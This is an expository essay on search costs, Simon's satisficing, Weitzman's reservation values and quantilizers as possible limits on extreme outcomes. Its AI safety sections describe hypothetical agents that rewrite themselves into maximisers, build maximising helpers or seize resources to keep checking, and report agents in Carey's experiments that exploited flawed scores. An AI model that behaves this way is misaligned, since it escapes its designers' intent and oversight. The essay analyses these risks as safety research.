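# Search costs, satisficing and resource rationality as limits on extreme outcomes

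## What it means to stop short of the best option

Search theory is a branch of economics and probability about looking for a good option when examining each one takes time, money or effort. A shopper comparing prices, a firm weighing up technologies and a program trying out designs all have to decide, after every option they examine, whether to take the best one so far or examine another. Anyone who stops early will usually miss the most extreme option. That is bad if the search is for a new drug, but good if it is for a way to do harm. It therefore matters how far short of the best option a rational searcher stops, and whether cheap AI systems, which can examine huge numbers of options, eliminate that shortfall.

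A harmless example shows the parts of a search. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team of mathematicians and computer scientists looked for the shortest walking route that visits 81,998 bars in South Korea and returns to its starting point. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the number of possible routes is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. A *draw* is any candidate option or strategy that the searcher generates and scores, in this case a route. An *evaluator* is whatever the searcher uses to score a draw, such as a test, a simulation, a model's rating or a real trial. Here it was a table of about 3.4 billion walking times, one for each pair of bars. *Search cost* is everything that one more draw takes, including money, computing, time and a risk of being stopped. The *achievable maximum* is the most extreme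 outcome that any available option would produce, whether or not anyone finds it. Here it was the shortest route, which takes 15,386,177 seconds to walk, or a little over 178 days.

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* shows how much time and computing the search took. Building the table of walking times kept 44 processor cores busy for about a day and a half. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, who writes software for finding good routes, found a route of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour of receiving the file. The next day he merged 47 routes into one of 15,386,177 seconds, which was later proved to be the shortest. The whole project, including the proof, took about three months and 44 years of processor time.

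Helsgaun's first route was 13,813 seconds longer than the shortest possible route, which is under four hours in a walk of 178 days, or about 0.09%. Someone who only wanted to visit the bars would have stopped there. The team continued because it uses such problems to develop and test optimization methods, and proving that a route was the shortest was worthwhile for that purpose. The options and the evaluator were the same in both cases, so the stopping points differed only because the searchers had different aims.

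No computer could have checked all those routes one by one. Instead, the team computed a lower bound, a length that no route can beat, and kept raising it until it equalled the length of the best route they had found. This is slightly at odds with *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), which lists itinerary problems among the tasks so large that the best option "cannot be identified by mind or machine". That is a fair warning about the whole class, since no known method solves every such problem quickly. But a particular problem, even a huge one, can have enough structure for a searcher to discard vast numbers of options together. Counting draws is a good way to think about search when the options reveal little about one another, but it overstates the difficulty when they reveal a lot.

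An agent that can compare every option without effort will, almost by definition, choose the best achievable one. This is roughly the agent of classical rational choice theory, who, as Artinger and colleagues describe it, has complete information about the alternatives and foresees their consequences. A random process compares nothing. If it picks blindly from a million options, it has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the best, and even ten thousand blind picks miss it about 99 times in 100. Brown and Cox (2011) make the same distinction in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrasting reasoning agents, who can research their options before choosing, with earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, likewise separate uncertainty that comes from chance from uncertainty that comes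 from an adversary. Most real searchers fall between these extremes because they cannot see every option but can draw repeatedly and keep the best.

### Three shapes of possibility

How much a searcher gains by drawing again depends on how the outcomes are spread. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats inventions as recipes that combine known ingredients. He recounts that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing how many combinations there are, reportedly replied, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" A probability distribution describes how common good and bad combinations are. The most important part here is its *tail*, which describes how quickly options become rarer as their outcomes become larger.

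Three distributions will serve as reference cases. In the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1 − x. No draw can exceed 1 and the average is one half, so no option is more than twice as good as the average one.

In the exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Outcomes have no upper limit, but each extra unit divides the chance by about 2.7, so the tail is thin. About one draw in 22,000 is more than ten times the average, and about one in 10^43 is more than a hundred times the average.

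The Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2 has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a large outcome falls slowly as the outcome grows. The chance of exceeding x is 1/x², so doubling x only divides the chance by four. The average is 2. One draw in 400 is more than ten times the average, and one in 40,000 is more than a hundred times the average. A few options are far better than all the others, and a patient searcher has a real chance of finding one.

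Jones shows that a searcher finds improvements equally often whether the tail is heavy or light. After K draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, so after 100 draws it is about one in 100 in all three cases. The size of the improvement does depend on the distribution. On average, a new record closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling in the uniform case, adds 1 in the exponential case, and doubles the old record in the Pareto case. Over a long search, the best of K draws therefore approaches 1 for uniform options, grows as the logarithm of K for exponential ones, and grows as the square root of K for Pareto ones.

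The uniform, exponential and Pareto distributions each represent a different family in extreme value theory. *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (Livanos and Mehta, 2024) sets out the theorem that if the best of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable pattern, that pattern belongs to one of these three families. Distributions in the same family can still behave differently. Jones places the lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, in the same family as the exponential, but its best draw grows considerably faster. Real options may well lie between the reference cases, and it is often hard to tell where, because the outcomes that would show this are rare and few people have observed them.

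### Three measures of an extreme outcome

"Extreme" can mean at least three things, and arguments about search tend to slide between them.

How extreme an outcome is can be measured by its size, such as the amount of money, time or damage, or by its percentile, meaning its rank among all the options. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) bases a measure of intelligence on rank. It takes the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, and converts it to bits by taking the base-two logarithm of its inverse. An outcome that only one option in 1,024 can match or beat counts as 10 bits. A commenter under the essay fairly objected that this leaves out the number of trials, but for blind drawing rank and trials are closely linked, because on average a fraction 1/(K+1) of all options beats the best of K draws. Each doubling of the draws therefore adds about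 one bit. The Korean bar route comes to roughly 1.2 million bits if only a few routes tie for shortest, a score that blind drawing would never have reached.

The remaining measure is the share of the achievable maximum. The exponential and Pareto distributions have no largest value, but any real set of options is finite and so has a best member. Suppose there are a million options, with outcomes that follow one of the three distributions. The table gives the average outcome of the best draw and, in brackets, that average as a share of the average achievable maximum.

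| Draws | Options that beat the best draw, on average | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 (50%) | 1.0 (7%) | 2.0 (0.1%) |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 (99%) | 5.2 (36%) | 17.7 (1%) |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9999 (99.99%) | 9.8 (68%) | 177 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | none | 1.0 (100%) | 14.4 (100%) | 1,772 (100%) |

A searcher who makes 100 draws ends up, on average, with an option in the top 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. But the value of that option can be nearly all of the maximum, about a third of it, or almost none of it, depending on the distribution. When options follow a Pareto distribution, the searcher gets only 1% of the maximum, though this is still almost nine times better than the average option.

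Mathematicians who study stopping problems use a share of this kind as their standard measure. In the game that Livanos and Mehta analyse, a player sees offers one at a time and must accept each or lose it for good. The *competitive ratio* is the player's expected result divided by that of a "prophet" who sees all the offers in advance and takes the best. As the number of offers grows, the ratio tends to 1 for uniform and exponential offers, and their formula gives about 0.80 for the Pareto case. Being unable to go back therefore reduces the player's expected result by at most about a fifth in these three cases. But looking is free in this game, and the player can wait through as many offers as the prophet sees. The much larger shortfalls in the table come from making few draws, and a rational searcher who wants the best outcome needs a reason to do that, such as search cost.

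### The limit argument and the erosion argument

The hope that search costs keep outcomes away from the extreme can be put as the *limit argument*:

1. Every draw costs the searcher something.
2. A rational searcher stops when one more draw no longer pays for itself.
3. That point lies well below the achievable maximum.
4. Therefore the outcomes that rational searchers bring about stay well below the achievable maximum.

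The worry about AI is the *erosion argument*:

1. The cheaper and faster the draws, the closer to the achievable maximum a rational searcher stops.
2. AI lowers the cost of a draw, and many copies of an AI system can draw at the same time.
3. Therefore AI moves the stopping point towards the achievable maximum.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows when a rational searcher should stop looking if each further search has a cost. In its model, Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it, and she keeps only the best reward she finds. Her best policy is to stop once that reward exceeds the *reservation value* of every unopened box, which is the reward in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the fee. *Resource rationality*, which means making the best use of limited time and computation, applies the same comparison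 to the decision to keep thinking.

Weitzman's result does not show that search stops well below the maximum, though. That depends on the actual costs and options, and it looks like the weakest premise in the argument. Helsgaun's search was within 0.1% of the shortest route after an hour, and when options are uniformly distributed, a hundred draws are enough to get 99% of the way to the maximum. The premise is more plausible when the distribution has a heavy tail, but the conclusion is then less reassuring, because an outcome can be a tiny share of the maximum and still be very large. For people harmed by a strategy, the size of the harm matters more than how far it falls short of something worse.

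The erosion argument is better supported on the direction of the effect than on its size, which depends on how rewards are distributed. Weitzman finds that the reservation value rises when search costs less or takes less time. It also rises when rewards are more spread out at the upper end, so searchers have more reason to continue when the largest outcomes are possible. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 takes the uniform searcher from 99% of the maximum to 99.99%, which hardly matters. The same increase takes the Pareto searcher from 1% to 10%, which makes the outcome ten times larger.

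The erosion argument has gaps too. Weitzman lists parallel search among the things his model leaves out, so the effect of many copies working at once needs a separate argument. Computing is also only one part of search cost. Weitzman points out in a footnote that the same mathematics covers a search in which opening a box may set off an accident that wipes out the rewards and ends the search. Cheaper computing does not by itself make such an accident less likely.

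Both arguments also assume that the searcher wants the best option that is worth its cost. In Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, which Artinger and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper, the searcher instead takes the first option that meets a set standard.

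## Satisficing and whether it bounds outcomes

A searcher who takes the first acceptable option seems less dangerous than one who wants the best, because they have no reason to keep looking for a more extreme one. Someone with modest aims might stop early even if searching further took no time or effort. Whether that keeps outcomes moderate depends on how high the standard is and how far the accepted option can exceed it.

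In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to replace the well-informed "economic man" of classical theory with an organism of limited knowledge and computing power. His main simplification is that this organism needs to score outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The boundary between the two is the *aspiration level*. His example is someone selling a house who counts any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon answers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by noting that offers may arrive one at a time, and that the seller may have to accept or reject each one before the next comes. The seller then takes the first satisfactory offer.

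The rule also saves work when all the options are available at once. The searcher first decides which outcomes would be satisfactory, then looks for an action that can lead only to those. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal variations, but because he was looking for a good move rather than the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

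Simon suggests, as a "vague principle", that an aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. For example, a house seller who knows little about the market will start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer meets it. Because the level can fall, satisficers usually find something in the end. But a searcher can also respond to failure by considering options that were not on the original list. In Simon's terms, the more persistent a searcher is, the more it widens the list instead of lowering the standard. Lowering the standard makes a mild outcome more likely, while widening the list may add options more extreme than any considered before.

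The upward adjustment weakens satisficing as a limit. Suppose a searcher sets the aspiration level so that finding an acceptable option takes 100 draws on average. That level is 0.99 in the uniform case, 4.6 in the exponential case and 10 in the Pareto case. If draws become so easy that the searcher is willing to make 10,000, the levels rise to 0.9999, 9.2 and 100. The erosion argument therefore applies to satisficers too if their standards follow the ease of search, and it is strongest when the tail is heavy. For a searcher who knows the costs and probabilities, the best aspiration level is Weitzman's reservation value, but Simon argued that real searchers usually don't know them.

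### How much satisficers give up

Whether settling early leads to poor results depends on what the searcher knows. Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than 60 years of research and found two largely separate traditions. One studies *risk*, where the searcher knows all the options, their possible outcomes and the probabilities. A calculation can then identify the best choice, and satisficing typically does worse. The other studies *uncertainty*, where nobody can list all the outcomes in advance, and intractable problems such as chess, where the list is too long to work through. In those settings, satisficing can beat more complex strategies, including the models of rational choice theory.

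The survey finds that satisficing can do better than trying to calculate the best option, but not that it usually does. It recommends testing strategies against one another on fresh data to see which does best. Still, the finding counts against treating satisficing as a handicap. People who devise a new strategy, for good or ill, mostly face uncertainty rather than known risk, so settling for an acceptable option need not leave them behind a rival who tries to calculate the best one.

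*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) measured how much satisficers lose when experimenters know the best option. Students at New York University chose among amounts of money written as arithmetic in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option took three or seven additions and subtractions to work out. The amounts came from an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, cut off at $35. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time, and on average gave up $3.12, or 17% of the most they could have won.

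A second experiment, with 76 students and 1,066 lists, showed how students stopped searching. The computer paid whatever a student had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so students had a reason to keep their best find selected throughout. Most worked through the options one by one, switched to larger amounts as they found them, and stopped once they held more than a certain sum. The table gives this experiment's results, including the researchers' estimate of that sum.

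| Options | Operations per option | Missed the best | Average loss | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $0.42 | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $3.69 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $1.62 | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $4.51 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $2.26 | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $8.30 | $10.84 |

A rule that students stop once they find an amount above a fixed level fitted about 86% of the observations for short sums and 78% for long ones, compared with 50% for stopping at random. A rule that they stop after a fixed time fitted badly. Students who found a large amount right away stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took longest.

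Harder sums lowered the stopping level, as search theory predicts when each draw takes more effort, but longer lists raised it, which the theory does not predict. Dean (2017) notes in lecture slides on the experiment that the best stopping level depends on the effort of looking and on the distribution, not on the number of options. Depending on the list in front of them, students from the same university set stopping levels from $6.36, which about one draw in five from this distribution exceeds, to $15.54, which only about one in 49 exceeds. This closely resembles Simon's moving aspiration level and suggests that people who see more possibilities come to want more.

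No option in the experiment was worth more than $35, so it cannot show how satisficers behave when a rare option is worth thousands of times the average.

### A floor with no ceiling

The students' losses show how far below the best option a satisficer ends up. When the outcome is a harm, it matters more how far the accepted option can exceed the satisficer's standard. An aspiration level sets only a minimum, so it does not limit this.

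How far the first acceptable draw exceeds the level depends on the tail of the distribution. If options are uniform between 0 and 1, the accepted option lies on average halfway between the level and 1. If options are exponential with mean 1, a draw that exceeds the level a also exceeds a + x with probability e^(−(a+x)) / e^(−a) = e^(−x). A fresh draw exceeds x with the same probability, so the accepted option is on average one mean above the level, however high the level is. In the students' case, the average overshoot would be about $4.

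With Pareto options, the chance that an accepted option exceeds x is (a/x)², where a is the acceptance level. The accepted option is worth 2a on average, but one in 100 is worth more than 10a, and one in 10,000 more than 100a. The searcher did not aim for these outcomes and would have accepted much less.

A satisficer does not necessarily end up with less than someone who searches for the best option on a limited budget. The next table compares a satisficer whose level only 1% of options meet, and who therefore needs 100 draws on average, with a searcher who makes exactly 100 draws and keeps the best.

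| Distribution | Aspiration level | Average first acceptable draw | Average best of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Pareto | 10 | 20 | 17.7 |

The satisficer does better in all three cases because it stops as soon as it finds a good option and keeps searching when it doesn't. A low level keeps outcomes down, and satisficing itself adds no further protection. Even a low level leaves some chance of an extreme result. A Pareto searcher with a level of 2 accepts one draw in four, and one in 10,000 of the draws it accepts exceeds 200, a hundred times the average option.

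The aspiration level also applies only to what the searcher measures, so it doesn't limit other effects. Someone who wants a modest sum of money may accept the first fraud that yields about that much, even if it also ruins thousands of people.

### Different agents under one name

Simon wrote about people and organisations. Writers on AI safety applied his term to artificial agents and gave it at least two further meanings. They usually describe an agent's aims with a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to every outcome, and they often use the number of paperclips as a toy example. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

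Simon's satisficer takes the first option it finds whose possible outcomes all reach the aspiration level a. A *capped maximiser* looks for the option with the highest E[min(U, a)], so any outcome above a counts as a. An *expected-utility satisficer* accepts any option for which E[U] is at least a.

The difference appears when options are gambles. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), an essay about AI agents, proposed a test case in which an agent that wants nine paperclips can take a 10^−100 chance of getting 10^101. The expected number is ten, although the agent will almost certainly get none. The table applies all three rules to this gamble and three other options, with an aspiration level of nine paperclips.

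| Option | Simon's satisficer | Capped maximiser's score | Expected-utility satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | accepts | 9 | accepts |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | rejects | 8.1 | accepts (expects 9) |
| 10^−100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | rejects | almost 0 | accepts (expects 10) |
| 1,000,000 for certain | accepts | 9 | accepts |

Of these rules, the expected-utility satisficer is the worrying one, because it accepts a tiny chance of a huge payoff as readily as a sure thing. Real people seem closer to Simon's version. When he gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute, they tried to invent safer alternatives that the problem did not offer. In the last row, however, all the rules permit making a million paperclips even though nine would be enough.

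*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) extends "satisficing" further, to large language models, with a method called SITAlign that maximises one main objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. This is close to a different suggestion of Simon's, that people judging a job or a house have a separate aspiration level for each feature. But SITAlign still pushes its main objective as high as the thresholds allow. The paper leaves open whether the method reduces overoptimisation, in which a system scores ever higher on a measure that no longer tracks what its designers want.

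### Whether satisficers become maximisers

Armstrong argues that satisficing would not keep an AI system safe if it could modify itself. A maximiser of U always makes the choice with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes does not, so expected U is at least as high if a satisficer turns itself into a maximiser. If the satisficer can easily rewrite itself and its current plan is complicated, becoming a maximiser is a simple way to reach its target. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against becoming maximisers, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

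A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, an expected-utility satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine because they meet her target, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally therefore reaches her target in expectation only if she becomes a maximiser before the toss.

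The arithmetic is correct, but the example relies on a target at the top of what she can achieve, since no plan gives more than nine on average. Becoming a maximiser helps only for targets above 8.5 and up to nine, which require the best plan. She could meet a lower target without switching, and switching would not be enough to meet a higher one.

The argument also depends on how a satisficer is defined, as several replies pointed out. A capped maximiser with a cap of nine values ten paperclips no more than nine, so both ways of playing score 8.5 and it has no reason to change. Another reply was that Sally could choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. She would then plan to refuse the nine without rewriting herself. Armstrong took this as further support, since a satisficer that plans ahead would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. But that holds only where less ambitious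 plans miss the target, because a satisficer with several plans that reach it can still choose among them as it did before.

By the end of the exchange, Armstrong agreed that the remaining dispute was about words. On his definition, satisficers tend to become maximisers, and on the rival definition they are already maximisers with a cap. I think the essay's title overstates its argument, which shows that becoming a maximiser is *permissible* for a satisficer but not that it is attractive.

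Nothing in the target itself settles which acceptable option the agent takes, so the outcome depends on which ones it meets first.

Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might avoid grand plans because they provoke opposition and modest demands are more likely to succeed. But a different commenter worried that a satisficer might build a maximising helper, which might keep going after the satisficer had what it wanted. This worried the commenter more than the possibility that a satisficer would rewrite itself.

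Armstrong later described agents that do not generally turn into maximisers (*Agents that don't become maximisers*, 2017). One such agent wants to keep its expected utility within a range, so that too much is as bad as too little. Suppose three actions yield 0, 5 and 10, one is removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two, aiming for an expected utility between 4 and 6. It averages 5 if it always chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, or if it always makes the opposite choices. Changing any single choice in either policy moves the average by at least 5/3, which takes it out of the range. Both successful policies therefore involve circular preferences, which no maximiser has.

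An ordinary satisficer has no upper limit, so if any option is acceptable to it, the one a maximiser would choose is too. With an upper limit, the maximiser's choice is no longer automatically acceptable. A related post, *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, describes a similar design, the "doubly-bounded satisficer", but says it has no direct use.

Armstrong himself points out that the upper limit doesn't keep every outcome moderate. The limit applies to an average, so the agent can mix an extreme policy with a useless one. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10 has the same expected utility as a certain 5.

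*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops the idea into an algorithm that aims for an expected total within a set interval. When one action would move the expected total away from its target, the agent randomises between that action and another that would move it in the opposite direction. An agent that starts as a satisficer, with the highest achievable value as its upper limit, can come to avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. This is the opposite of the drift Armstrong first predicted, although the target is still an average.

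### Standards that keep the search going

A capped maximiser may also never be sure it has finished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised this worry about an AI told to make a limited number of paperclips, and Armstrong's essay likewise mentions an agent that would "obsessively count" the ones it had made. If the agent's score is capped at 9 and it believes there is a 1% chance that it has no paperclips at all, its expected score is 9 × 0.99 = 8.91. If each check halves the chance of failure, the first adds 0.045 to the expected score, the second 0.0225, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that loses no score by checking never stops, and it might take over more and more resources to check more thoroughly.

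Adding a search cost fixes this in the example. If the search cost of each check is equivalent to losing 0.001 of a paperclip, the sixth check is still worth making but the seventh is not. A search cost is needed to limit the agent's effort because a cap on utility limits only how much the agent wants.

An unreachable target can also keep a satisficer searching. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) simulated this in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* with a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Their agent gives each machine a value of ρ(r − S), where ρ is the machine's share of past tries, r is its average payout so far and S is the aspiration level. It then plays the machine with the highest value. If any machine's average payout is above S, this rule favours machines above S that the agent has tried often.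 If none is, all the values are negative, and a rarely tried machine has the value closest to zero. Playing that machine raises its share and lowers its value, so the agent moves on to another.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines, each with a payout probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the best of the eight pays out about 89% of the time. With the level fixed at 100%, the agent never settled, and its *regret*, the total expected payout it lost by not always playing the best machine, kept growing at a constant rate. Letting the agent lower its level in response to evidence reduced the regret, much as Simon's falling aspiration level would suggest.

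This agent did worse with an unattainable standard, because it kept going back to poor machines. But every try in a bandit problem is also an action with consequences, so where real-world trials can hurt people, a search that never settles could do harm without finding anything the searcher wants. Shinriki and colleagues also note that if the standard lies between the best machine and the second best, only the best is satisfactory, so satisficing is the same as optimising. Sally's target had a similar effect. The closer a standard is to the achievable maximum, the less satisficing differs from optimising.

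### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that limits how far an agent can stray from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, calls it a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the best 10% when q = 0.1.

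Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that quantilization is safer because an action with probability D in the trusted distribution is chosen with probability at most D/q. Summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, for any kind of harm that is never negative. Suppose one action in a million in the trusted distribution causes a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then at most one in 100,000 with q = 0.1, and at most one in 10,000 with q = 0.01. If q is one in a million, the bound reaches 1 and offers no protection.

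Simon's satisficer is a quantilizer if it draws at random from the trusted distribution, with q equal to the share of options it would accept. Taking the first acceptable option therefore limits how much more likely any particular extreme option becomes, but not how extreme the accepted option can be. Search costs can unintentionally impose a similar limit on a maximiser. If they restrict it to K draws, the chance that a given option turns up is at most K times its chance in one draw, so 100 draws give this limit the same value as q = 0.01.

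All these bounds depend on the distribution from which candidates are drawn. A bound that lets the chance of disaster rise 100-fold still keeps it small if disasters are one in a million draws, but rules nothing out if they are one in 50. A searcher that learns to propose better candidates, or sets out to find harmful ones, changes the distribution, so bounds based on the original one no longer apply.

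Quantilizers are a partial answer to Armstrong's argument. Handing control to a maximiser may be an excellent way to reach a target, but if people almost never do it, it has a very low probability under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1/q, so the action remains possible but unlikely.

Critics reply that a quantilizer is still an optimiser, but one limited to choosing about log2(1/q) bits of its strategy. For q = 1/1,024 that is 10 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. In a numbered list of random draws from the trusted distribution, about 1/q draws are enough to include one from the top fraction q, and naming its number takes about log2(1/q) bits. An optimiser with that many bits, plus a small fixed number for describing the list, can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if a strategy that takes n bits to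 describe makes up about one in 2^n of the distribution, a quantilizer with q near 2^−n does at least about as well as the best n-bit strategy.

The critics conclude that quantilizing adds little to the older idea of restricting an AI system's output, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory. However, the two agents are equivalent only in how well they score, and their actions may differ. The optimiser keeps a bound like the quantilizer's if it can use its bits only to choose among samples of human behaviour, as when two bits let it pick the best of four things a person might have done. It loses that bound if it can use the bits to specify any short computer program, because the program may be one no person would ever run. The assumption that short strategies are common also fits random programs better than human actions. Whether outcomes are bounded therefore still depends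 mostly on the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer can lose its performance guarantee even when the trusted distribution is good. Carey splits an agent's true performance into a score that its designers measure and a part that they leave out. If the omitted part can only lower performance, and lowers it by k on average in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average measured score minus k/q. This guarantee fails when the omitted part can also raise performance without limit. In that case, either plain imitation or plain maximising gives the best guarantee, depending on how much the omitted part can lower performance.

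Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple video-game tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. Agents trained to maximise a flawed score exploited it. One learned to lean forward and fall over instead of walking, because its score rewarded leaning. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks. They clearly beat simple imitation in only one, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the task where theory gave them a guarantee. Because the experiments were small and the quantilizers approximate, the results are better evidence that maximisers exploit flawed scores than that quantilizers solve the problem.

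MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The bound could weaken with each step. If an agent quantilizes with q = 0.1 every time, a particular sequence of two actions can become 100 times as likely as in the trusted distribution, and a sequence of six can become a million times as likely.

How much a quantilizer gives up for this protection depends on the tail of the distribution. With a million options, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets on average 99.5% of the achievable maximum in the uniform case, about 39% in the exponential case and about 1% in the Pareto case. It gives up most where the best options are worth most, which is also where a developer has the strongest reason to want a maximiser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, mentions a different restraint, making optimisation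 pessimistic or robust so that a system avoids the worst outcomes of actions with uncertain consequences. Such a system has to recognise which outcomes would be bad, whereas a quantilizer's bound holds even for harms nobody has thought to measure.

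## When another draw is worth its cost

A satisficer's aspiration level can come from habit, advice or the first few options it meets. A searcher who wants the best result after search costs has to calculate the level instead. The textbook example is Simon's house seller, who receives offers one at a time. In this version, each offer costs the seller the same amount to obtain, and the seller knows the distribution the offers come from. *House-Hunting Without Second Moments* (Ferguson and Klass, 2010) lists four papers that introduced and solved this problem in 1960 and 1961. The solution is a single number, the reservation value.

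### Deriving the reservation value

Suppose the best draw so far is worth z and one more costs c. If the new draw, X, is no better than z, the searcher keeps z and has gained nothing. If it is better, the gain is X − z. The expected gain is therefore E[max(X − z, 0)], and the draw is worth making as long as this exceeds c. A higher z leaves less to gain whatever X turns out to be, so the expected gain shrinks as the search succeeds. The reservation value r is the point at which gain and cost are equal:

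E[max(X − r, 0)] = c

*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, shows that this equation has exactly one solution for any positive cost.

In a simple die game, a player pays 60 cents per roll, may stop at any time, and then receives the highest number rolled so far in dollars. If that number is 3, the next roll has a one in six chance each of adding $1, $2 or $3. The average gain is $1, which is more than the 60 cents the roll costs, so the player should roll again. If the highest number is 4, the average gain is only 50 cents, so the player should stop. The equation gives a reservation value of $3.80.

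This rule looks only one draw ahead, which can be a mistake in other problems. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives a case in which stopping pays 1 now, 0 after one step and 2 after two. Someone who looks only one step ahead takes the 1 and misses the 2. That cannot happen to the die player, because the best roll so far never gets worse. If the next roll is not worth its cost, no later roll will be either. The chapter calls problems with this property monotone and proves that looking one step ahead is optimal for them, given a technical condition when the number of steps has no limit.

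The reservation value also stays the same throughout the search. The player can't recover money already spent, and independent rolls give no information about future ones, so the decision with a 3 in hand is the same after one roll as after fifty. In *Search*, a survey of the economics literature, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) point out that the reservation value changes if the searcher's situation does, for example because draws become more expensive, good options run out or the searcher learns something about the distribution. If draws become more expensive, the reservation value falls, and an option the searcher passed over earlier may become good enough.

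As long as the level is constant, a searcher never goes back to an earlier option, because anything good enough to take would have ended the search when it appeared. The house seller therefore uses the same level whether or not old offers stay open. *Applications. Markov Models* uses this to show that the reservation value is also the expected result of the whole search after costs. A seller who turns down an offer that will not come back is in the same position as at the start, so the seller should accept an offer only if it is worth at least as much as a fresh search. The die player accepts a 4, 5 or 6. These average $5, and getting one takes two rolls on average, which cost $1.20, so the expected result is $3.80.

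An observer would find it hard to tell this searcher from a satisficer, since both take the first option above a fixed standard. But a searcher who calculates the level lowers it when each draw takes more resources and raises it when each takes fewer, while a satisficer with a fixed standard does neither. The students in Caplin and colleagues' study only partly fitted this calculation, because their levels also changed with the length of the list. An agent that wants as much as it can get will also stop early if searching takes a lot of resources, and will go further once it takes few, so we can't infer modest aims from an early stop.

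### Long shots first

Searchers often have several different sources to draw from. Weitzman showed that each source has its own reservation value, which comes from the same equation and depends only on that source's cost and rewards. The searcher should start with the source that has the highest reservation value and stop when the best find exceeds the reservation values of all remaining sources.

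This can put a source with a low average ahead of one with a high average. In Weitzman's example, a research department could make the same product more cheaply with either of two processes, alpha and omega. The department has to develop a process to learn how much it saves, and will use only one. Alpha saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Weitzman's example also includes interest for the time that development takes, but *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) leaves it out, which simplifies the arithmetic.

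| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Average saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Average saving minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

The department should develop omega first because it has the higher reservation value. Alpha's reservation value solves 0.5 × (100 − r) = 15, which gives r = 70, and omega's solves 0.2 × (240 − r) = 20, which gives r = 140. Omega goes first even though alpha is cheaper, has a better average result and has a better worst result.

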